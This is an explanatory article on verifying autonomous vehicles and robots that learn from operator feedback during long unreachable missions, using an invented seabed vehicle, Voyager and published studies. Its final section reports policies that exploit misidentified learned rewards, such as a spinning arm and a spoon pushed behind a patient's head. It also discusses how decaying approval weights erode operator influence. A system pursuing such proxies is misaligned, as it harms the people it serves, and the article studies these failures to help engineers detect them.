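# Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems That Learn from Operators During Years-Long Missions

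## Autonomous systems that cannot be brought back, and what checking them means

An autonomous system takes a goal from people and works out for itself how to reach it. Some of these systems, such as space probes beyond the planets, rovers on Mars and vehicles on the deep seabed, work where nobody can reach them. Engineers test such a machine before it leaves, and the results still describe it fairly well as long as its software stays the same. But if operators can train the machine from a distance by judging what it does, each judgement may improve it but also makes it slightly different from the machine that passed the tests.

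The best-documented long missions run software that does not learn, such as the path planner on NASA's Perseverance rover, so an invented vehicle is the clearest example. Suppose a research institute puts a tracked vehicle called Limpet on the seabed, 4,000 metres deep, for a five-year mission, with no ship coming back for it. Limpet samples mud and photographs animals at a series of sites. Once a week it makes one large decision, which route to take to the next site, for a total of about 260 over the mission. After each decision, Limpet exchanges a little data with its operators through a relay at the surface.

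In week 40, sonar and cameras might show two ways forward, a short climb over a ridge and a longer run across flat mud. Limpet's software scores both for energy, slope and the risk of bogging down, picks the mud, and drives Limpet across it. On arrival, Limpet sends up a few kilobytes of data with the route, both scores, the energy spent, how far the tracks slipped, and one small picture. The operators see that the tracks slipped badly and send back a short message that ranks the ridge above the mud. A training algorithm uses the ranking to make small changes to the scoring software, so soft ground scores a little lower in week 41.

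The scoring software is Limpet's *policy*, the rule a system uses to choose an action from what it observes. The ranking is *operator feedback*, meaning any judgement a human operator sends that can change the policy: a label, a ranking, a corrected plan or a takeover of control. A bare order ("take the ridge next week") does not count unless the policy changes as a result. Operators can teach a system through feedback partly because judging is easier than choosing. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, observe that a good path through rough terrain may be hard to pick, but that knowing that getting stuck is a bad outcome is much easier. The week-40 ranking is less reliable than that judgement because Limpet never drove the ridge, so the operators are guessing from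 a few kilobytes of data how the drive would have gone.

### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written specification. *Validation* means checking that it meets the need it exists to serve, including needs that the specification missed. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) define verification in nearly the same way in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* and deliberately leave validation aside.

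Say Limpet's specification has three rules: never climb a slope above 15 degrees, always keep 30 per cent of the battery in reserve, and reach each new site within seven days. In testing, the policy follows all of them. Once on the seabed, it also learns a behaviour that none of them forbids. Mud that Limpet has already driven over is firm and takes little energy to cross, so the policy keeps choosing routes along its old tracks, and the biologists on shore keep receiving samples of mud that a heavy vehicle has squashed. Limpet passes verification but fails validation. This is a realistic problem, and the fixed sampling pattern of Benthic Rover II, a real seafloor vehicle that the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) in California operates, was designed in advance to avoid it. According to SciTechDaily, the rover moves ten metres between samples and keeps off its previous path.

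The opposite failure can also happen, where the vehicle breaks its specification but delights its operators. For example, Limpet might take nine days to go round an underwater landslide and arrive with a full battery and excellent samples.

Feedback that fixes a validation failure can make an earlier verification result out of date. When the biologists complain about squashed mud, the operators start ranking old-track routes last, which solves that problem. But the retrained policy needs fresh ground every week, and some of it is steep. Limpet's earlier test covered only the old policy, and nobody has checked whether the new one stays within the 15-degree limit.

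Test evidence for a policy can stop applying even if the policy doesn't change, because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested the policy and those in which it now operates. Engineers who tested Limpet on firm sand near the coast learned little about how it handles deep ooze. Limpet also causes some of the shift itself, because its tracks alter the seabed. Leahy and colleagues count changes that a system makes to its own environment among the sources of uncertainty that make verification hard. Retraining adds more shift, since a policy that has learned to prefer ridges will encounter more rock than it did in testing. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a workshop series, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) conclude that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in the context it assumes, and that assurance is therefore "not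 once and for all".

### Three arrangements for learning

Limpet's operators could leave this vehicle's policy unchanged after the lesson of week 40 and file the ranking for whoever builds the next one. A policy that does not change after deployment is called a *frozen policy*. Its large advantage is that the evidence from before departure still applies to the policy on the seabed, which leaves distribution shift as the main concern. The disadvantage is that known faults stay. If the operators notice the squashed samples in week 40, they must override the policy by hand or put up with the fault for the remaining 220 weeks.

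A *gated update* is a change to the policy that people test on the ground and approve before they send it to the system. The operators collect rankings for some months, retrain a copy of the policy on shore, and rerun the earlier tests to check whether anything that worked has broken (a *regression test*). If the results satisfy them, they transmit the new version. This process delays updates and uses scarce link capacity. It also depends on how well the operators can reproduce conditions on the seabed, which they know only through Limpet's sparse weekly reports. If they test the new policy on mud that differs from the mud on the seabed, they may approve a bad change.

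Under *onboard learning*, the deployed system changes its own policy without approval of each change. After the ranking arrives, Limpet retrains itself overnight and drives with the new policy the next morning. Limpet can also learn from data too bulky to send home, such as hours of motor readings. However, the operators can no longer examine a policy before Limpet uses it. By week 100, Limpet runs a policy that exists nowhere else, and nobody on shore can rerun the old tests on that policy unless Limpet has enough spare bandwidth to send up a copy. Tate and colleagues argue that systems like this may have no "end of test phase". Leahy and colleagues suggest that such a system should itself work out how far its changes have weakened its original verification, and perhaps run new simulations to update it. They concede that somebody would then have to verify the component that does this re-verification.

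Real designs can mix these arrangements. Limpet might estimate track slip with a component that learns on board while its route choice stays frozen. Each component then needs its own evidence, along with some evidence that they work together. Regulators have begun to define in advance which changes a developer may make to an approved product. This approach most resembles the gated update.

### What retrieval provides, and what remains without it

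Most engineers who have doubts about a machine in the field can retrieve it. Benthic Rover II works at the depth where Limpet would, and a ship recovers it at the end of each deployment, which typically lasts a year. According to SciTechDaily, the crew downloads the data, swaps the battery and returns the rover to the seabed. With the vehicle on deck, a crew can also look for corrosion, replace a worn part, or run a test with someone ready to shut the machine off. Because Limpet could not be brought back, its operators would be unable to inspect it, repair it or retest it under supervision in this way.

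Owners of these systems also lose the option of recall. Tate and colleagues propose licensing a learning system somewhat like a human driver, for particular missions in particular conditions. When learning changes the system's behaviour, it repeats its regression tests and gets a new licence, wider or narrower than the old one. If the new licence is narrower, the owners may be able to reset the system to its original state. A monitor that detects its decisions drifting from the intended standard might also trigger a "recall" of the unit. Limpet's owners can retest only a stand-in, and they cannot recall Limpet itself. They can still reset it, provided that it still stores the original policy and still has the hardware that policy requires.

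That second condition is a serious one. Voyager 1, a NASA probe that runs fixed software plus whatever engineers send it, and learns nothing, stopped returning readable data on 14 November 2023, according to NASA (2024). The team restarted the computer that packages the data and tried to return it to its earlier state, but NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* reports that it still returned no usable data. A command sent on 1 March 2024 then produced a readout of that computer's entire memory. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* describes a plan to compare it line by line with a readout from before the fault. The cause was a single dead chip that had held part of the code, which no reset could have fixed. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that normal science operations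 were back by June 2024, about seven months after the fault began.

Operators can still do a great deal through remote diagnosis and updates, though slowly. They can also keep a twin on Earth, either a second copy of the vehicle or a good simulator, and try each change there first. MBARI offers an open-source simulator for its long-range underwater vehicles. The Voyager team used Voyager 2 as a twin for Voyager 1, swapping three heating-related devices for lower-power ones on Voyager 2 about six weeks before doing the same on Voyager 1 in September 2026. One weakness of a twin on shore is that it does not age as the vehicle on the seabed does.

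The last remedy is a safe mode, a stable configuration in which the system pauses normal work and waits for help. In October 2026 Voyager 1 switched to backup thrusters on its own and missed two scheduled contacts. Its signal returned after 48 hours, before engineers had sent any command to fix the problem, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). Safe modes give engineers time to diagnose a fault, but they do not help with a policy that drives well but to the wrong places, because that behavior does not look like a fault.

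### Delay, data rate and endurance

How much of a visit's work can be done remotely depends on the communications link. In November 2026 Voyager 1 reached a distance of one light-day, so a command takes 24 hours to arrive and the reply takes another 24. NASA's *Spacecraft* gives a command rate of 16 bits per second and a normal return rate of 160. At those rates a one-megabyte file, enough for a small neural network of about 250,000 numbers, would need almost six days of unbroken transmission to send and about fourteen hours to return. A single ranking ("ridge above mud") would take a second or two to send. That difference is one reason to send judgements to a distant system instead of whole policies, and it pushes designers towards onboard learning in the systems they are least able to check.

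Ocean vehicles are much closer, but their operators still have to wait. MBARI's long-range autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) travel at 0.5 to 1 metre per second and use a satellite link perhaps a few times a day, according to MBARI's *Long-range AUV (LRAUV)*. The link works only at the surface, so the vehicles must interrupt their surveys to use it. NOAA's *Depth Profile* shows that the need for regular communication cut one such vehicle's dives short during a 69-hour deployment in July 2025. Benthic Rover II, which operates at 4,000 metres, cannot communicate directly with shore. A surface robot visits each quarter, exchanges sound signals with the rover and relays the results by satellite. Limpet's weekly exchange is about thirteen times as frequent as the rover's.

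The long-range fleet's deployments are much shorter than five years. A single vehicle can travel more than 1,000 kilometres over several weeks, according to MBARI, which is developing an offshore recharging station to extend deployments to six months or more. MBARI reports that the eight vehicles have together logged over 36,000 hours offshore, or a little more than four years. Limpet alone would log nearly 44,000 hours in five years, without servicing.

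### Why years matter as well as distance

An autonomous vehicle is much harder to verify when nobody can reach it for years rather than a week, partly because its hardware drifts away from the machine that engineers tested. Voyager 1 loses about 4 watts of power a year, and NASA now lists two of its ten science instruments as switched on. Most of the others were switched off to save power, but two were switched off because their performance had degraded, one of them in January 1980, less than three years after launch. A sonar that slowly comes to read five per cent short is worse for a learned policy than one that fails outright, because the failure is easy to notice, whereas the policy goes on applying the rule it learned from accurate readings to the short ones. Leahy and colleagues call for methods that can distinguish a system outside its proper operating conditions from a system whose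 model of those conditions is wrong. They say that existing monitoring techniques were not designed to detect a model that no longer fits.

The surroundings also change, even in the deep sea. *Abyssal Benthic Rover, an autonomous vehicle for long-term monitoring of deep-ocean processes* reports substantial variation between weeks, seasons and years at a single station over more than five years. A trial of a month or two before departure would have captured only a small part of that variation.

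A system can also fail validation without changing at all, because its sponsors' goals have changed. NASA built the Voyagers to survey the outer planets. They now study the edge of interstellar space at a cost of $5–7 million a year, and Foust (2026) reports in *Light-day journey* that the agency has promised to re-examine how it extends old missions. If Limpet's sponsors decide in year three that they care more about carbon in the sediment than about animals, the specification will immediately be out of date, as will the roughly 100 rankings that trained the policy to favour good animal sites.

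Finally, people leave during long missions. TechRadar's *The people that built the spacecraft are not alive anymore* reports that the last of the original Voyager engineers still on the project retired in 2016, aged 80, and that much of the paper documentation has since been lost or scattered. Today's team works from decades-old documents whose authors did not foresee today's faults, and it needs time to establish what a new command will do before sending it. The team faces this difficulty even though people wrote Voyager's software line by line. An operator who joins Limpet's team in year four would inherit a policy shaped by some 150 judgements from colleagues who may have left. Unless those colleagues also recorded their reasons, the newcomer could not tell a considered preference from a bad guess about a ridge.

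## Training a policy on operator feedback over a slow link

By year four, the 150 judgements used to train Limpet's policy would still be a small training set. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that a large study of learning from human preferences needed more than 5,500 labels per policy to train software on Atari games. At one label a week, Limpet's operators would need over a century to collect that many. A training method for a distant vehicle therefore has to make good use of each message, usually by keeping the number of things to learn small.

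Operators can give feedback by correcting a proposed plan, labelling pictures or taking over the controls. Much recent research on robot arms uses takeovers to collect feedback, but they need a live link.

### Learning from a corrected plan

In *coactive learning*, the system proposes a plan, the operator improves it slightly, and an algorithm adjusts the system to favour plans like the improved one. The operator never has to find the best plan. In *Coactive Learning with a Human Expert for Robotic Information Gathering*, Somers and Hollinger adapted the method for scientists who plan routes for underwater vehicles.

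Their planner gives each route a utility score, U = w · φ. Here φ is a list of the route's features, such as the information it would gather and the risk it would run, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. Without learning, somebody has to set such weights by hand. For example, Hollinger and Sukhatme, in *Trajectory Learning for Human-robot Scientific Data Collection*, describe software that moves a scientist's waypoints away from ships and land, which cut simulated collision risk by up to 51 per cent. The scientist still has to decide how far the software may depart from the original route for the sake of safety. Coactive learning estimates this kind of trade-off from the operator's edits:

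w(new) = w(old) + λ × [φ(improved route) − φ(proposed route)]

The learning rate, λ, sets how far one edit moves the weights. If the operator changes nothing, the weights stay as they are.

Suppose Limpet's planner gives information a weight of 1 and risk a weight of −0.2. It proposes a route with information 6 and risk 4, which scores 5.2. The operators move one waypoint off a steep bank, which leaves a route with information 5 and risk 1. With the old weights, that route scores only 4.8. The edit changed information by −1 and risk by −3. Multiplying these changes by λ = 0.1 and adding them to the old weights gives new weights of 0.9 and −0.5. The improved route now scores 4.0 and the original 3.4.

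The same edit lowers the score of every other risky route, including routes nobody has looked at. This is how the method learns from so few examples, but it also makes a new regression test necessary after every edit. The test is easy to arrange over a slow link because the change consists of only two numbers. Two 32-bit weights would take four seconds to send at Voyager 1's command rate, so each lesson could be a gated update.

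The basic formula gives every edit the same influence, including edits that make a route worse by mistake. These mistakes do the most damage late in training, when the proposals need little correction and the edits that still change the weights are mostly errors. Mathematicians have proved limits on how much work coactive learning demands of an operator, but the proofs assume that each edit is at least locally the best one available. Somers and Hollinger accept that people don't meet this standard. Their version keeps all the earlier estimates of each weight, fits a normal distribution to them and uses its mean as the new weight, or uses the median when there have been only a few updates. This treats an occasional bad edit as an outlier, so it has little effect.

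Somers and Hollinger compared the two versions by showing a human planner utility maps computed from target weights of −10 for risk and 30 for information. Each version went through 20 trials, and the planner improved 16 routes in each trial. The basic version swung after bad edits even late in a trial, while the new one built up error more slowly. They report that the new one learns reliably within 10 to 15 updates, or about three months of Limpet's weekly exchanges. The planner was improving a score on a map, though, so the trials tested whether the algorithm could recover a preference the researchers already knew. A biologist's unwritten preferences may be harder to learn.

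They also tested the method at Puddingstone Reservoir in California, where an EcoMapper underwater vehicle followed routes at the surface. They trained the planner before each run, so the vehicle carried a frozen policy. In one test they taught the planner to seek deep, cool water. The learned ratio of the depth weight to the temperature weight was −2.47, and the vehicle measured a ratio of −2.48 along its route. On a route that a human planned for the same goal, the measured ratio was 2.45, which the paper prints without a minus sign. In another test the goal was water 6 metres deep at 27°C. The learned ratio was 2.56, but the measured ratio was 1.564 on the planner's route and 1.495 on the human's.

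The agreement between the computer's route and the human's is better evidence than agreement between a route and the weights, because the best route under a weighted score need not have features in the same ratio as the weights. But Somers and Hollinger point out a gap in this evidence. Deep water in the lake is usually colder, so a planner that had learned only to go deep could have produced much the same route as one that had learned to prefer both deep and cold water. The error would show up only after distribution shift, such as a move to a lake with warm springs at the bottom.

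The thesis *Efficiently Learning Human Preferences for Robot Autonomy* adds a method in which operators rate one candidate plan or rank several instead of editing routes, much like Limpet's ranking in week 40. A statistical model selects which plans to show them, to find the kinds they like best. This method did well in simulated lake missions, but the thesis's field trial covered only coactive learning.

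### Learning from a few labelled pictures

Coactive learning relies on features that the designers listed in advance, which is a problem on a seabed that nobody has seen. In *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020) instead have the vehicle learn a *reward model*, a function that predicts how highly operators would value an observation or outcome.

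In their design, the vehicle takes a photograph at each step and reduces it to a short list of proportions, such as 70 per cent one visual type and 30 per cent another. It learns these types from its own images and has no names for them. Neighbouring patches of seabed tend to look alike, so the vehicle can predict which types lie ahead. When the link is free, the vehicle sends one photograph home, and an operator labels it interesting or not interesting. The vehicle refits the reward model to all the labels so far. It then scores candidate routes by the interest it expects along each, follows the best one, and picks the next photograph to send.

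The reward model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the proportions into a probability of interest. The number of labels such a simple model needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, so it can learn from a short list with far fewer labels than from raw pictures. Jamieson and colleagues cite earlier work in which learning from natural images took hundreds of queries, which is too many for a deep-sea mission.

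This counts as onboard learning because nobody approves each new version of the model. The reward model contains only a handful of weights, so the vehicle could easily send it to shore for inspection. However, those weights refer to visual types that the vehicle has also been revising, so people on shore would also need a copy of the types before they could test anything.

With so few questions available, the vehicle has to choose them well. Jamieson and colleagues describe these criteria:

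- *Entropy* measures how uncertain the vehicle is about one picture. If p is the predicted chance that the picture is interesting, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which peaks at 1 bit when p is 50 per cent. The vehicle sends the picture with the highest entropy.
- *Information gain* is the present entropy minus the entropy that the vehicle expects to remain after the answer. This criterion passes over an uncertain picture if its label would hardly change the model.
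- *Regret* is the reward that the vehicle expects to lose by choosing a route without the answer. For each possible answer, the vehicle finds the route it would then prefer and calculates how much better that route is than its current choice, scoring both with the new label. It averages these gains according to how likely each answer is.

Suppose Limpet can take one of two routes, and one label is enough to establish whether the operators find a whole type of seabed interesting. Route 1 crosses ten patches of type A, which has a 60 per cent chance of being interesting. Route 2 crosses eight patches of type B, which has a 30 per cent chance. Type C has a 50 per cent chance and is on neither route. The expected number of interesting patches is 10 × 0.6 = 6 on route 1 and 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 on route 2, so Limpet would take route 1 if it learned nothing more.

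| Picture sent | Entropy (bits) | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.97 | Stay on route 1, gain 0 | Switch to route 2, gain 2.4 | 0.4 × 2.4 = 0.96 |
| Type B | 0.88 | Switch to route 2, gain 8 − 6 = 2 | Stay on route 1, gain 0 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |
| Type C | 1.00 | Stay on route 1, gain 0 | Stay on route 1, gain 0 | 0 |

Under the entropy criterion, Limpet sends a picture of C, even though the answer cannot affect where it drives. Information gain also selects C here, because one label removes all uncertainty about any type. Under the regret criterion, Limpet sends a picture of A, because a "no" would prevent a worthless trip along route 1.

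Jamieson and colleagues simulated regret, information gain, random choice and sending pictures at regular intervals, but not entropy. They generated 30 artificial maps of 100 by 100 cells, with smoothly mixed seabed types. For each map they invented an operator's interests and marked each cell as interesting or not at random, weighted by those interests. A second experiment took its seabed types from an expert's annotations of a real coral reef image. The simulated robot started with no labels and moved one cell per step for 300 steps, choosing among 50 candidate routes at each step. The researchers imitated a narrower link by lengthening the wait between a request and its label.

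Over 69,120 simulations, the regret criterion matched or beat the others at every link speed, and at some speeds it collected up to 17 per cent more reward per mission than the next-best criterion. The choice of criterion matters most at moderate link speeds. On a fast link the operator labels nearly every picture, so the choice makes little difference, and on a very slow one the mission ends before the robot has learned much. The benefit of adapting to feedback also shrinks as the link slows. Adaptive robots collected up to 230 per cent more reward than preplanned back-and-forth surveys at high bandwidth, but only up to 29.7 per cent more at very low bandwidth.

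Information gain still produced the more accurate reward model over the whole map, and on a five-year mission that accuracy may matter more than the lost reward. A model trained by the regret criterion can stay inaccurate in places the vehicle currently has no reason to visit, and those places may become important if the sponsors change their aims. Operators who want to examine the model on shore would also prefer the more accurate one. A mission could reserve some of its questions for information gain, although Jamieson and colleagues did not test combining the two criteria.

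The regret criterion also ignores future routes. It gives C no value because neither of this week's routes crosses C, but next week's might. *Enabling human-multi-robot collaborative visual exploration in underwater environments*, Jamieson's 2024 thesis, introduces a risk-based rule for choosing questions that overcomes this. Simulated robots using the thesis's new reward model and planner together found 25 to 75 per cent more targets on real reef maps than baseline surveys did.

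In the 2020 simulations, the robot also waited for each answer before asking the next question. Limpet could send several pictures in one weekly exchange, but five pictures chosen separately may not make a good batch. If one label is enough for type A, sending four more pictures of A wastes bandwidth.

### Learning when an operator takes over

In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm while it worked. An operator watches the arm constantly and takes control whenever it seems about to fail. Their system, Sirius, learns from both the operator's actions and the timing of each takeover.

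Sirius sorts its records into demonstrations from before deployment, ordinary robot actions, takeovers, and the moments just before a takeover. The policy learns by imitation, and each record gets a weight:

weight = share of training that the class should have ÷ share of the data that it actually has

Liu and colleagues weight the training data so that takeovers count for half of it. If takeovers make up 10 per cent of the data, each one counts five times. They give the 15 robot actions before a takeover a weight of zero, reasoning that the operator has just judged them to be bad. Fifteen actions took about two seconds, their operator's average reaction time.

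Sirius was tested on two simulated tasks and two physical ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods, over three rounds of deployment and retraining. The reported improvement in success rate over the best earlier methods was 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on hardware. The hardware figure is based on one training run per method and 32 trials of the resulting policy, so each trial changes a policy's success rate by about three percentage points. Operators also had to take over less in later rounds.

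Long missions would fill the memory of such a system, so Liu and colleagues tried several rules for discarding old runs. The best rule discarded the runs with the fewest takeovers first. The limit was 500 runs, which was 15 per cent of the data for one task and 30 per cent for the other. With this limit, the policy did at least as well as with all the data, and training converged twice as fast.

In Sirius, retraining produces a new policy for the next round, so operators can check that policy for safety before the round begins. The method does not require this check, so updates are gated only if someone adds it.

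Sirius's successors mostly try to reduce how much operators have to watch the robot. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) adds a monitor that predicts anomalies. Both the monitor and the policy learn from each round's data, so operators would have two changed components to test after every round. *ARMADA* (2025) detects failures automatically and cut the rate of human intervention by 23.3 percentage points over three evaluation rounds, against 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA started from a higher rate. With *TimelyDAgger* (2026), the robot decides when to ask for help under a fixed budget of expert actions. This method gave the best success rate after training in 13 of 15 simulated settings. *UniIntervene++* (2026) has a second learned agent do most of the intervening, with a human as backup.

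A falling takeover rate can be misleading as evidence of safety. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that fewer interventions do not indicate improvement if failures increase. Operators also intervene less as they come to trust the robot, whether or not that trust is justified.

Over a slow link, a takeover is usually impossible because the operator's command arrives too late. Limpet's operators could use takeovers to train the policy before departure, or on a twin kept on shore, but the policy would then learn about the twin's surroundings rather than Limpet's. Current policies are also difficult to send over a slow link because they are so large. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy with 3 billion parameters and trains it on eight large processors. At two bytes per parameter, sending that policy over Voyager 1's command link would take about 95 years.

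*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a class of methods that keep the original policy fixed and learn a small correction to add to its output. Sending this correction over a slow link would take much less data than sending a new policy, and operators could switch the correction off to return to the tested original. They would still have to test the two together, because even a small correction can push a safe action over a limit.

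### When feedback is sparse

In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) measured how incomplete feedback affects learning. A simulated robot learned to sort objects while a teacher judged its actions correct or wrong. When the teacher judged every action, all 1,000 training sessions succeeded. When the feedback covered 90 per cent of the possible combinations of situation and action, 784 sessions failed to converge on the correct solution. At 70 per cent, none succeeded.

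Missing feedback did more harm here than wrong feedback. When the teacher commented on everything but was wrong 30 per cent of the time, every session still succeeded, though more slowly. A robot can average out occasional errors if the teacher is mostly right, but it has no feedback to learn from where the teacher has never commented.

Other sources of guidance fixed much of this. In some sessions the teacher also signalled which action to take, and the robot worked out what the signals meant. With these instructions, all the sorting sessions succeeded even at 70 per cent coverage. When the robot also had a built-in reward for completing the task, they all succeeded at 10 per cent coverage. However, instructions were available for every situation, far more than Limpet's operators could provide.

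The built-in reward is therefore the more realistic remedy for a distant vehicle. *Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Path Following of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses one because a human trainer cannot reward an underwater vehicle while it is running in the ocean. The vehicle learns from both human rewards and a reward that it calculates from its heading and its distance from the intended path. This method was tested only in simulation, where it did about as well as human rewards alone or slightly better.

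Feedback can also stop altogether. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (*DQN-TAMER*, 2018) trained simulated agents to navigate a maze and drive a taxi, and cut off the feedback after 30 attempts. An agent that learned only from feedback stopped improving. Their agent, which estimated the task's built-in reward and the observer's approval separately, kept improving using the built-in reward alone.

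Their agent chooses the action with the highest combined score:

score = (weight on task reward × predicted task reward) + (weight on approval × predicted approval)

The weight on approval shrinks by 0.01 per cent at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. This does no harm in the maze, because the observer and the built-in reward both favour reaching the goal. On a long mission, it would gradually erase the operators' influence, including any lesson that corrected a fault in the built-in reward. If Limpet's built-in reward favoured easy ground, the vehicle might slowly return to its old tracks. A designer who copies this method for a years-long mission should probably keep the weight on approval from shrinking to nothing.

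### When feedback arrives late

Arakawa and colleagues also delayed the observer's judgements. In the maze, 30 per cent arrived at once, 60 per cent one step late and 10 per cent two steps late. Adding prompt feedback to the task reward helped the agent learn faster than it did without feedback, but the delays removed that benefit because the agent attributed many judgements to the wrong move. Their own method instead applies each judgement to several recent moves, and it worked even though it assumed the wrong pattern of delays.

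Limpet can easily avoid this confusion, because a message labeled "week 40, ridge above mud" identifies the decision it refers to, however late it arrives. The remaining problem is the number of decisions Limpet makes before it receives feedback. It chooses one route a week and hears from its operators once a week, so it would repeat a mistake once at most. If it used the same link to learn how to steer, and adjusted its steering every minute, it would make about 10,000 adjustments before the first correction. Feedback over a slow link is therefore much better suited to infrequent decisions, such as choosing routes and sampling sites, than to steering.

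An operator can also be late to notice a problem. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the operator takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. To measure the effect, they trained a simulated walking humanoid on equal amounts of takeover data with different delays. A computed expert supplied the takeovers.

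| Average delay of takeovers | Reward (higher is better) | Early termination (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

One remedy for late takeovers is to have the operator rate afterwards how late each one was, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash already under way. An algorithm then infers which earlier actions probably led to the takeover and trains the policy to avoid them. In a simulated motorway task with human experts, this cut the share of drives that ended in a crash or off the road from 85 to 34 per cent. However, the training required more than 2,200 takeovers, and the share rose to 58 per cent when less accurate ratings replaced the experts' ratings.

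Limpet's operators, like a driver who grabs the wheel at the last moment, react late to a problem that began earlier. Their weekly report from Limpet shows that the tracks slipped badly, but it may not show the turn an hour earlier that led onto soft ground. The operators could mark how early they think the trouble began. They could also have Limpet include a few readings from before the trouble in its report, if the link has enough capacity.

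Finally, operators may respond promptly but the new policy may arrive late because people want to test it first. On four tasks for a two-armed robot, Gu and colleagues compared a policy that updated repeatedly during a session with one that stayed fixed while they collected operator takeovers and was trained on them afterwards. Each policy made 20 unaided attempts per task. They succeeded equally often on one task, and the continually updated policy had one, one and two more successes on the others. Gu and colleagues call the results comparable. If waiting reduces performance so little, operators have a good reason to prefer gated updates. But each session lasted less than an hour, and the operator could take over instantly throughout. A fault that persists for months while people test a correction could do much more harm on a real mission.

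### Simulated operators and short trials

Many of these results come from simulated operators, who are more consistent than real ones. The operator in Jamieson and colleagues' simulations always gives the same picture the same label, and the teacher in Najar and colleagues' simulations has a single preferred way to do the task. Zhu and colleagues note that most robotics research on learning from preferences replaces people with a computed reward because people are expensive. This leaves out the effects of boredom and of changes in what an operator finds interesting.

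Real corrections are much less reliable. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a study of eight people familiar with remote control of robots who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. They also tended to step in when the robot's progress had stalled, some time after the mistake that caused the stall. A method like Sirius, which gives takeovers half the influence on training, could amplify many poor corrections if its operators were no better than these. Liu and colleagues used only one operator per task, so their results cannot show how much the choice of operator matters.

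Real operators may also see less than simulated ones. In Jamieson and colleagues' simulations, the robot received the correct mixture of seabed types at every location and didn't have to recognise them in photographs. On a real mission, the camera may be dirty, the water cloudy and the images heavily compressed, so both the vehicle and the biologist could misjudge the seabed.

The trials were also short. Somers and Hollinger stopped after 16 edits, Liu and colleagues after three rounds of retraining, and Jamieson and colleagues after 300 steps. Those 300 steps outnumber Limpet's 260 decisions, but the simulated seabed never changed and the simulated robot never wore out. Gu and colleagues say they did not test whether the robot retains what it learned over the long term, or how much the results vary between repeated sessions.

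A policy that keeps learning may lose an early lesson it still needs, such as how to cross a kind of slope it meets once a year. It may also keep a lesson for too long. To save memory, Sirius keeps the runs with the most takeovers, whatever their age, and over five years many of those could come from the vehicle's first months, when it drove poorly. In year four, Limpet might still be learning from the bad slip of week 40, which it recorded when its tracks were nearly new.

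## Whether the learned objective is what operators want

Limpet's reward model could match every ranking its operators sent and still favour routes they would reject. The rankings cover only the routes and pictures that people judged, and many different objectives fit the same rankings. Saisubramanian (2024), in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy*, warns that overall performance scores can hide such faults. For example, a cleaning robot might score well for clean floors while spraying water on the power sockets. Saisubramanian therefore wants testers to assess what a system has learned as well as how well it performs, and to start while it is still learning.

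### A proxy that fits the labels

A *proxy* is something that accompanies what operators want in the training data but isn't what they want. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so a program can do well by learning only to run right. Similarly, if sponges on the seabed grow mostly on dark rock, a reward model trained on biologists' labels could learn to value the rock instead of the sponges.

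Engineers usually test a learned model on labels that they kept out of training. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) reports that a reward model can pass this test and still produce a very bad policy. The researchers simulated a robot arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a patient with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch. They used a computer to generate preference labels from a known true reward, so they could compare the learned objective with the intended one. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of runs and tested it on 1,770 comparisons between new runs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

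| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. Speed had correlated slightly with good performance in the training runs, so the reward model scored faster motion slightly higher, and the spinning arm gained far more from its speed than any run in the data. Under the learned reward, the spinning policy scored 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. In the feeding task, nearly every training run brought the spoon from in front of the face, so the labels were consistent with "further back is better". The resulting policy moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

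The held-out comparisons missed these faults because they came from the same kinds of runs as the training data. Training a policy means searching for the behaviour that the reward model scores highest, and this tends to find behaviour that nobody has judged and that the model overrates. A higher score on the held-out comparisons does not reliably lead to a better policy. With errors in the labels, some reward models that scored 99.5 per cent led to worse policies than models that scored 98.5 per cent. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy but did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the model needed.

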